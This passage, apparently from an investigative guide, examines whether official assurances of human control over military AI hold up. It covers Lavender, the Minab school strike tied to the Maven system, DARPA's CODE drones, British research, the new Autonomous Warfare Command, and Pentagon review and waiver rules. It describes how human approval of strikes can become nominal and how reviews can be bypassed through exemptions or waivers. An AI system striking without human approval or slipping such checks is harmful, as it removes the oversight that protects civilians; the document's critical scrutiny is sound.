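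Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say early reports of reviewers deciding in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept in their rules of engagement. If they are right, this is an important correction, but it mainly moves responsibility from reviewers to commanders. A reviewer can follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong targets if commanders accept a low level of confidence.

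If the disputed figures are right, the length of the list alone would not explain why each check took only 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Thirty people could spend ten minutes on each name in the same five weeks, and a large army could find thirty people. A wish to strike quickly, or a belief that longer checks were unnecessary, would explain the short checks better.

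Lavender makes recommendations to people and is not a weapon, so a promise about autonomous weapons may not cover it. To judge whether an officer's approval was a meaningful check, an investigator would need records showing what evidence the officer opened, how long the officer looked at it, and how many names officers rejected.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, most of them young children, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later put the number at 157.

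Some of the background is well established. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. It had its own website, and satellite images showed a playground. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

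That is one target every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to check the school, because planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance and several teams can work at once. Staffing may be more revealing. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps with Maven and twenty people could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An investigator would want to know how many of the people no longer needed had been checking the evidence.

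Accounts of what went wrong in the Minab school strike rest mostly on officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials also said that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and mentioned cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians.

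AI's role in the error is less certain. The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Former military officials had told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. These accounts are compatible, since people can supply bad data and then trust software to catch it.

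No public evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, but this was not a finding of the inquiry. It is unclear who approved the target, how long that person had to decide, and what evidence they saw.

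Cooper's assurance could be true even if the approval was worthless. If the person who approved the strike saw only the old database entry, studying it for longer would not have revealed a school. They needed a recent image, the analyst's note or the school's website. If the officials' account is right, staff also thought Maven was checking the age of the intelligence, while its maker thought this was somebody else's job.

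### People make mistakes without machines too

A defender of automation can fairly reply that unaided humans also kill the wrong people. In the third friendly-fire incident of 2003, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its side had mistaken for an enemy one. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger officer in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

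Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He still opposes letting machines decide to kill in ground combat, where he thinks judging people's intentions matters too much. His case also shows that having several sources that agree is not the same as having independent information, since all of his agreed and all were wrong.

Operators sometimes reject correct information from the machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule that people should always distrust the computer would have made this accident more likely.

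It is therefore useful to compare the errors of people alone, the machine alone, and the two together. A better machine can reduce errors even as the human check becomes weaker. Suppose the system in the earlier table improved until only 1% of its nominations were wrong, and its reviewers, trusting its record, caught only 20% of those. About 0.8% of the approved targets would be wrong, compared with 2.2% when the careful reviewer checked the worse system. A military could reasonably prefer the better machine. But the low error rate would be due almost entirely to the machine, so the government should defend the weapon with evidence of its accuracy from tests in realistic conditions, rather than by saying that a human decides.

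### What better interfaces and training can do

An interface is everything an operator uses to watch and control a system, from screens to buttons. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that interfaces let operators monitor a weapon and deactivate or override it. Interfaces give operators control only if they are easy to use and the operators have enough training. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more complex.

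Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people think critically about a machine's recommendation and verify it independently. A screen for reviewing targets could, for instance, show the age and source of every image and ask for the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's. It could also make refusing as quick as approving, and treat no response as a refusal. Each of these features takes time or makes the military forgo some attacks. An investigator can look for them in a demonstration or a user manual, and their absence would suggest that the designers cared more about speed than careful review.

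Some designers add displays that show how an AI system reached its conclusion, but these explanations are a less reliable remedy. Puscas thinks these efforts are important but warns that they add complexity, which can compromise human control. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A clear diagram of how the software classified a building would not have helped at Minab if the software had used the same outdated record.

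Training can make operators more or less likely to question the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technologies in different ways, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible. CSET also found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so good training does not make up for a bad interface. The training syllabus is worth requesting because it can show whether operators practise dealing with false alarms. If it contains none, as seems to have been nearly true of the Patriot crews' training, operators will have had little practice at rejecting the machine's recommendations.

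Since the Minab strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Such software could catch an old photograph that a tired analyst overlooks. But it would need information from outside the targeting database, and someone would need the time and authority to stop a strike when it raised a warning.

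## Following research calls, requirements and budgets

A government has to describe a weapon before engineers can build it. It publishes calls for research, writes requirements, asks its legislature for money and plans tests, often years before any weapon exists. Officials write these documents for engineers and budget committees rather than to reassure the public, so they are a useful check on an assurance of human control. But they are easy to misread, because agencies cancel research, explore ideas that nobody intends to use, and study weapons to defend against them. "Autonomous" may also mean only that a drone can fly itself.

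### What each kind of document can show

| Document | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research call | What an agency wants to make possible | That anyone will build or buy a weapon |
| Capability requirement | What a weapon must do before the military will accept it | That the weapon can do it, or that commanders will use it that way |
| Competition rules | What earns a company points or a contract | How a design behaves in ways the judges don't score |
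| Budget line | How much a government has spent or wants to spend, and at what stage | How much of the money goes to each function, unless the description breaks it down |
| Test plan or result | What the system had to do, and under what conditions | How it will behave in other conditions, or what orders crews will get |

Requirements are usually better evidence than research calls, because a company that misses a requirement can lose the contract. Money already spent is better evidence than money requested, because a legislature can refuse a request. Competition rules also show what companies have an incentive to build. The Ukrainian trial of guidance modules, for example, rewarded hits made after the pilot had let go of the controls.

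The main question for any of these documents is which function of an attack the money will automate. A drone that takes off, navigates and keeps formation by itself may still wait for a person to approve every attack. Software that recognises targets is harder to judge, because it can either help an operator choose targets or choose them itself. A requirement to attack newly found targets while the link to the operator is down is much clearer, since nobody can approve those attacks as they happen.

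A budget for thousands of drones also doesn't show whether they can coordinate without their operators, since it could pay for drones with or without that ability. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes an imagined battle between two large robot forces that differ in this way. One side has 500 drones that divide the targets among themselves, even when jamming has cut them off from their operators. The other side also has many robots, but they can't organise themselves like this.

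### A misread advertisement

In early 2019 the US Army advertised for help with ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* describes the aim as giving ground-combat vehicles autonomous targeting at least three times faster than a human. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing in AI* (2019) attributes the resulting alarm to the notice's buzzwords, which insiders understood very differently from everyone else, including civilian AI experts.

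The Army told Quartz that it wanted to help soldiers, not replace them. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, said ATLAS was mainly meant to give tank gunners more time to respond. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought even this went too far. The Army also said the notice did not "represent a change in DoD policy towards autonomy in weapon systems", as Sophos News (2019) reports. This was weak reassurance, because the policy did not require a person to approve each attack.

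A more useful question would have been what exactly had to be three times faster. Suppose a tank crew needs eight seconds to find a target and aim, and four more to decide whether to fire. If only the finding and aiming must be three times faster, they take less than three seconds, and the gunner has about five more seconds to decide. If the whole attack must be three times faster, the crew has four seconds for everything, and the decision alone would use them up. An assurance that the gunner still decides would then mean much less.

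### CODE: drones that cooperate without a link

In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. The programme developed software to let drones work as a team when an enemy jams their communications. DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2015), a budget document, lists $8 million for CODE in the 2014 fiscal year, $25 million in 2015 and a request for $27 million in 2016.

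The money was for software, simulations and flights by test aircraft, not for a weapon that combat units could use. But DARPA planned for attacks from the start. It wanted to distribute "kinetic, and non-kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks and others such as jamming, among small aircraft, and to reduce the time needed to attack a target.

DARPA was less clear about supervision. Its *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) says the drones would recommend team actions to a supervisor, "who would approve, disapprove or direct the team to collect more data". The next sentence says the drones would "find targets and engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement". That could mean that the supervisor approves each attack, or that the supervisor approves a plan and the drones attack whatever the rules allow. Both statements remain,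 with small changes, on DARPA's web page for the completed programme, *CODE*.

Russell wrote in 2015 that two DARPA programmes "foreshadow planned uses" of lethal autonomous weapons. One of the programmes, Fast Lightweight Autonomy, aimed to have small quadcopters fly around obstacles indoors at up to 45 miles an hour. Scharre replies in *Army of None* that these quadcopters were unarmed and did not look for targets, so they had no more to do with autonomous weapons than self-driving cars do. Russell conceded that the programme was not aimed only at weapons, but said that a developer of autonomous weapons would want indoor navigation. That is true, but such a developer would also want better batteries, so the argument would count against a lot of ordinary research.

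Russell's claim fits the other programme, CODE, much better. Scharre found that DARPA had told developers to assume that the link to the commander would carry no more than 50 kilobits a second, about the speed of an old dial-up modem. A small picture of a target takes up 10 to 20 kilobytes, so the link could carry one every two to three seconds, which is enough for a person to approve each target. DARPA's instructions did not clearly require that approval, but they did require developers to provide targeting information that would let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase.

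Two videos about CODE also gave different impressions of human control. In one from May 2016, an operator draws a box on a map and sends a group of drones to destroy the anti-aircraft weapons inside it. The drones report a missile system with 90% confidence, and send a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, which stops just short of a hospital. The operator is in the loop, and clicks "Yes" to approve the attack. In the other video, drones are flying towards a target that a person has chosen when an unexpected one appears. One team turns to attack it, apparently without asking for permission, while a commander supervises, so the commander is only on the loop for that target.

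Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that the final decision "is with humans, period". When Scharre asked whether a person would have to authorise every target, Tousley said that would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be more relaxed in an intense war. He saw his job as showing what was possible, so that commanders had the option. If research agencies work this way, their papers can show whether engineers have found a way to do without an approval step, but will seldom show whether a future weapon will have one.

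By November 2018, DARPA's CODE program had tested drones for three weeks in Arizona. A human commander gave objectives to up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. When communications failed, the drones continued "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). In these conditions, they searched for both planned and unexpected targets and carried out simulated attacks on them.

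Under the 2012 directive then in force, as Sophos News quotes it, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not, after losing communications, select and attack targets that an operator has not already selected. A real weapon that behaved like the drones in Arizona would probably have broken this rule and counted as autonomous, unless an operator had selected the unexpected targets beforehand as part of a specific group. DARPA's account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

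Russell was therefore right about what CODE would make possible, but the evidence does not show that anyone had planned to use it that way. After the programme ended in 2019, the software was due to go to the Navy. I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA’s CODE* reports that a Navy aviation centre was offering it to the rest of the Pentagon. The next step would be to look for a requirement or contract to put the software on an armed aircraft, and to check whether it requires an approval step.

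### British denials and British research

The British government said that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them". Drone Wars UK (2018), a small campaign group, compared this statement with Britain's research spending and said that the Ministry of Defence was nonetheless funding technology that would support armed autonomous drones.

*Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018) breaks an armed drone down into its functions and surveys British research that could automate them. Burt relied on public sources and Freedom of Information requests, and called the result only a "peep behind the curtain". He asked the Ministry of Defence for a list of its weapons that can select targets automatically, and learned that it did not keep one.

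The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, spent about £14.4 million on uncrewed aircraft in 2015–16, 77% of it on outside contracts. It spent another £25.2 million on sensors, though not all of them were for drones. The projects varied a great deal:

- A large drone would identify a target and hand it over to a smaller one, which would track it.
- A single operator would run four missions at once, with an on-screen assistant to point out unforeseen problems.
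- A competition called "Many drones make light work" sought ways for one person to command a swarm of more than 20 drones.
- A drone would land on a perch like a bird.
- A £1.5 million competition sought longer-lasting power supplies for portable robots.

Burt's main inference is sound, since the ministry was paying for technology that an armed autonomous drone could use. But none of these projects called for a drone to attack without approval, and all of them could also help a drone that waits for approval. The handover of targets comes closest to an attack, but the smaller drone's job was to track the target. Burt himself writes that humans still controlled the use of force by armed drones and that he expected a trend towards supervised autonomy.

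Some press coverage was less careful. The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals* reported that the government was funding research into weapons that could kill without direct human input. The ministry insisted that there would "always be a human at the wheel", in the words of The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* (2018). This assurance did not answer the study either, because a ministry can promise a human operator and still pay for research that would make the operator unnecessary.

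The spending does not prove that the denial was false. A government can study swarms without intending to build a fully autonomous weapon, especially under the narrow definition that Britain used at the time. Burt's survey of existing weapons contains better evidence. He adopts the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is much like the Pentagon's. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun meets that definition, so Britain already had an autonomous weapon. Burt discusses the Phalanx but also writes that "truly autonomous" weapons do not yet exist, which suggests that he is using a narrower definition there.

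He also quotes a 2011 doctrine note in which the ministry predicted that uncrewed aircraft would eventually be able to find and attack mobile targets independently, though probably not much before 2030. Although this was not a plan, it shows that the ministry expected the technology to arrive during the careers of people then designing its aircraft.

Drone Wars UK asked the government to publish a yearly report on the research it funds into military autonomy. Outsiders could then see which projects had ended and which had led to weapons, instead of guessing from a single year's project titles.

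### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026, which she wanted to be "small, smart, cheap, and many". Three months later, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected people to end up as supervisors, particularly if the military used swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under senior review.

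These statements describe a plan to buy more vehicles at a lower price. They neither show nor rule out that Replicator paid for vehicles that can attack without human approval. To check the official assurance, a reader would need the requirements for each type of vehicle.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for autonomous warfare needs the same caution. A large total would show that autonomy is a priority, but it could pay for cargo boats and scout drones as well as weapons. The descriptions of planned work are more useful, as they were for CODE. They are slow to read because the money is spread across the armed services, and most of it is likely to stay with them under the Pentagon's latest plans.

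Those plans centre on Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created by memorandum on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, Hegseth gave the work to an office that manages uncrewed systems across the Pentagon. By early July, he had ordered the creation of that office (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In an October letter covered by MeriTalk, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project, described how they would choose systems. They set their next deadlines in a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

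| Date in 2026 | Document | Main contents | What it shows about approving attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September | Hegseth's memorandum | A path to the new command by 1 October 2027, advice on spending, and a new way of buying systems | Nothing specific |
| 1 October | Army guidance | Faster fielding of several kinds of system by the 2028 fiscal year, including "autonomous fires" | The Army wants autonomy in weapons, but the guidance may leave approval to a person |
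| 19 October | Letter from West and Strasiser | Competitions, exercises and combat performance decide which systems to expand or cut | It depends on what the judges count as good performance |
| 30 November | Memo from West and Strasiser | Talks with Congress by 31 December, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and initial capability by 1 October 2027 | Nothing specific |

The command's mission is mostly about scale and cost. Vincent quotes the memo as calling for "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and for "winning the cost exchange", which in practice means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. The published accounts of these documents mention no order to build a weapon that attacks without approval.

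The phrase "autonomous fires" most needs following up. "Fires" is the military term for attacks with weapons such as artillery and missiles. The phrase could describe a launcher that drives itself into position and then waits for a person's order, or one that finds its own targets. The Army's list extends well beyond weapons to river and sea resupply, reconnaissance, and systems that clear a path through obstacles. The requirement for each system should specify what happens between finding a target and firing at it.

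The October letter could also affect human control without mentioning it. In the letter, West and Strasiser promise that "evidence will decide outcomes", as MeriTalk reports, and some of that evidence will come from competitions. Under the jamming in the earlier illustration, 100 drones would score 48 hits if they needed live approval and 80 if they didn't. Judges who counted only hits would choose the model without an approval step, even if nobody had intended to buy such a model. They could prevent this by deducting points for attacks that no person approved, and the competition rules would show whether they did.

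The project is also meant to let regional commanders choose the mix of systems that suits them, so an assurance about one region might not hold in another if commanders there have chosen different drones.

Congress may produce a clearer record. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line, making the spending easier to follow. The Senate must also confirm the commander, and senators could use the hearing to ask which systems need approval for each attack. But the Pentagon may not have to wait for a new law. The National Law Review summary concludes that the President can create the command under existing law, though some of its budget and buying powers may need legislation. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but reports that under the November memo the Defense Secretary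 "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

### Money for interfaces, tests and safeguards

A search for words like "autonomous" and "lethality" will turn up the documents that worry people most. Spending on operator interfaces, testing and safeguards is just as important to search for, because a military that intends to keep people in control has to pay for these things.

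Some of this spending went to CODE. DARPA's budget document lists a "supervisory interface" in its 2015 plans and a "human interface" in its 2016 plans, but gives no separate sum for either. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) announced a second phase with eight companies, partly aimed at reducing the "cognitive burden on human supervisors". A lighter burden can give people more time to think about each attack. It can also let one person handle more drones, and DARPA wanted each commander to have six or more. The number of drones per operator in the final design would show how the military had used the time saved.

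Britain's Dstl ran a programme for handling military data, worth up to £6 million in its first two phases. Dstl wanted better teamwork between people and machines and, according to Burt, ways to free up personnel. If the Ministry of Defence used the new software to replace the staff who check information, a project meant to help operators could leave them with less support.

Tousley's biggest worry about autonomous systems was testing. He told Scharre that the technology was advancing much faster than the ability to test it, and that commanders would never use a system they did not trust. CODE funded testing tools, including a network that simulated enemy threats. But a test that measures whether a drone reaches and hits its target may not measure whether it would attack without approval.

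The Senate committee's bill would give the new command authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review summary. That could make testing more realistic, because the people who use the systems would help design the tests. But a command created to speed up the use of drones would be judging whether its own drones were ready.

DARPA has also funded work on ethics. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme (DARPA, 2024). The researchers are to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a task would be for an autonomous system, and how ready the system is to perform it. These benchmarks could act as a safeguard, but only if someone requires weapons to pass them. The programme also suggests that DARPA takes the prospect of autonomous weapons seriously, because there would be less need to measure a machine's ethical readiness if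 a person were going to approve every attack.

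## Checking reviews, waivers and targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An official can cite this review to support an assurance of human control, so a reader needs to know which weapons it covers and what the reviewers look for.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense directive requires senior review of every autonomous weapon system unless its intended use fits an exemption. The table applies these rules to some weapons from the earlier sections and a few others.

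| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that a pilot fires at a radar she has picked out | No | It is semi-autonomous, provided it has no autonomous mode |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against equipment |
| Gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base while a soldier supervises | No | The same exemption covers bases with people in them |
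| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy drones to disrupt | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| Sentry gun that can fire at intruders by itself | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Munition that searches an area for a type of tank | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defensive |

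The defensive exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", the military term for equipment. A gun protecting a base would need senior review if it could also pick out and shoot people climbing the fence.

Weapons that defend crewed ships and staffed bases are exempt from senior review only when they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles don't have to meet that condition. As worded, the exemption could cover an armed drone boat that protects another drone boat by sinking a patrol boat that comes too close. An operator would have to be able to stop the attack, and officials would have to count the patrol boat as materiel despite its crew. Officials might well reject that reading, but the question will come up more often as the Pentagon buys more uncrewed vehicles.

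The directive is less clear about the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Under its main text, no weapon with an intended autonomous mode qualifies, but officials using its flow chart, which is meant to help them apply the rule, must answer whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". If a drone can attack alone but its crews have orders never to use that mode, the main text seems to require a review because the mode exists. An office that relied on the chart could answer that it intended only semi-autonomous use, and skip the review.

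Tan describes one weapon that raises this problem, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drones as having an "operator on the loop", and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still decide whether to attack. The drone is semi-autonomous if its software enforces that rule, but has an autonomous mode if only the crew's procedures do.

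An approval also covers later versions of a weapon, unless their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. The directive doesn't define a substantial difference. Training the tank hunter to recognise one more model of tank might not count as one, but training it to recognise lorries probably would.

Under the directive, the under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires officials to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. An investigator should ask for these documents early, because they would show how an office classified a weapon and why.

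### What the reviewers check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The directive requires all three approvals each time, so one refusal should stop the weapon.

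| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What officials verify before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on the attack | The weapon is designed to finish within the intended time and area, or else break off or ask an operator; the plan for its use takes account of risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | No separate item |
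| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, an interface they can understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
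| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

A weapon that met every item on this list would be safer than an unreviewed one. However, the tank-hunting munition could still pass, because no item requires a person to approve each attack. Passing senior review is therefore good evidence that officials examined the weapon's limits and testing, but not that the weapon has an approval step.

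The second review does not repeat the check on time and area limits, but the directive separately requires tests that give enough confidence that weapons will stay within those limits. An investigator should therefore ask for the test results as well as the design.

Experiments need neither review, but sending a prototype into operational use counts as fielding. A unit that tried out a new autonomous drone in combat could not avoid the review required before fielding by calling the drone a prototype.

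The reviewers depend on other people's work, and some of the offices that do it are short of staff or money. The Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts had been filled by February 2026, according to KJZZ. The division helps teach project teams about the Pentagon's AI guidelines, which the reviewers must take into account. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. A review can still take place with fewer testers, but the signatories will have less evidence.

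### Waivers for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, so an official whose colleagues had refused to approve a weapon could ask the Deputy Secretary to let it go ahead. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to test weapons, review their legality and design them for human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply when a waiver is granted.

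Congress has since made waivers harder to hide. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an unofficial copy of the law, shows that the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex. The rule also applies to waivers issued under any directive that replaces the current one.

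The committees may still learn of a waiver too late to prevent its first effects. If the Deputy Secretary signed one on 1 March, the notice could arrive on 31 March, after troops had used the weapon for weeks. A decision that a weapon is exempt also lets it go ahead without senior review, but does not require a notice. The committees should learn more from a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon must send them until the end of 2029. The same 2026 law added legal reviews to that report.

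### Legal review

Legal review applies to more weapons than senior review does. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would forbid them to use a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews.

The Department of Defense directive requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. The lawyers must consider domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

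A favourable opinion means that Pentagon lawyers think troops can use the weapon lawfully. It does not mean that a person will approve each attack, because American policy does not treat that as a legal requirement. The opinion also depends on how the lawyers expect troops to use the weapon. They could reasonably approve the tank hunter for an empty valley, but that would be little evidence that troops could lawfully use it over villages.

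The Pentagon now wants some of these opinions quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. According to an official release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

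There is a good case for this, because drones can kill people on a base while a tested defence waits for paperwork, and a second identical review would add little. But many guns that shoot down drones are exempt from senior review, so the legal and safety reviews are the main checks left. The memo also requires officials who refuse a request to send a written explanation to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Neither account mentions a similar duty to explain an approval, which makes approving a request easier than refusing it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 10 November that Hegseth had reissued what appears to be the same memo, so the later version is the one to quote.

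### What the Pentagon has disclosed

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson stated that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) contrasts this with the period after the directive's 2023 revision, when officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon. When the reporter asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons, a spokesperson had nothing to add.

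A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said a little more at a conference in August 2023, telling the reporter, "We have started that process", but adding that the details were "not unclassified". Starting the process could mean that a weapon was under review, or only that officials had begun preparing to apply the new rules.

More recent accounts describe similar reticence. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* called the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

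Tan goes further and argues that the directive can naturally be read to mean that the American military does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text doesn't support this, because it permits such weapons after review and cannot show whether officials have approved one. Tan also acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying them.

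If the public record shows no senior reviews, there are three likely explanations:

- **Nobody built a weapon that needed one.** The Pentagon may have funded research and experiments but never taken an autonomous weapon of the relevant kind into formal development. A contract or budget document for a later stage of work would count against this, especially if it required the weapon to find and attack new targets without a link to an operator.
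- **Officials classed every weapon as exempt.** They may have treated each one as semi-autonomous or defensive. Their written exemption decisions would show this, and would also show whether any of those weapons had an autonomous mode that crews had orders not to use.
- **Officials carried out reviews and kept the results secret.** The yearly reports to Congress should then describe approvals that the public cannot see.

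If the 2019 statement that no weapon had required a review was true, there had been no secret review before then. Officials might have had no autonomous weapons to review, or they might have read the exemptions generously. The later refusals to comment are consistent with either explanation, and also with a secret review.

The Pentagon won't publish how many weapons officials reviewed, refused, exempted or waived each year, though an enemy would learn very little from these totals. It released one such total in 2019, when the number was zero. It has good reasons to keep some other details secret, since an enemy who knew how a weapon selected targets could learn to deceive it. Until the Pentagon publishes such totals again, an official who cites senior review to defend a particular weapon should at least say whether that weapon went through it.

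### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack, but did not announce the change. The revised document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg was the first to describe it, in a report that NDTV carried in June. The latest public version dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It predicts that these will evolve into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

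The Pentagon official who replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

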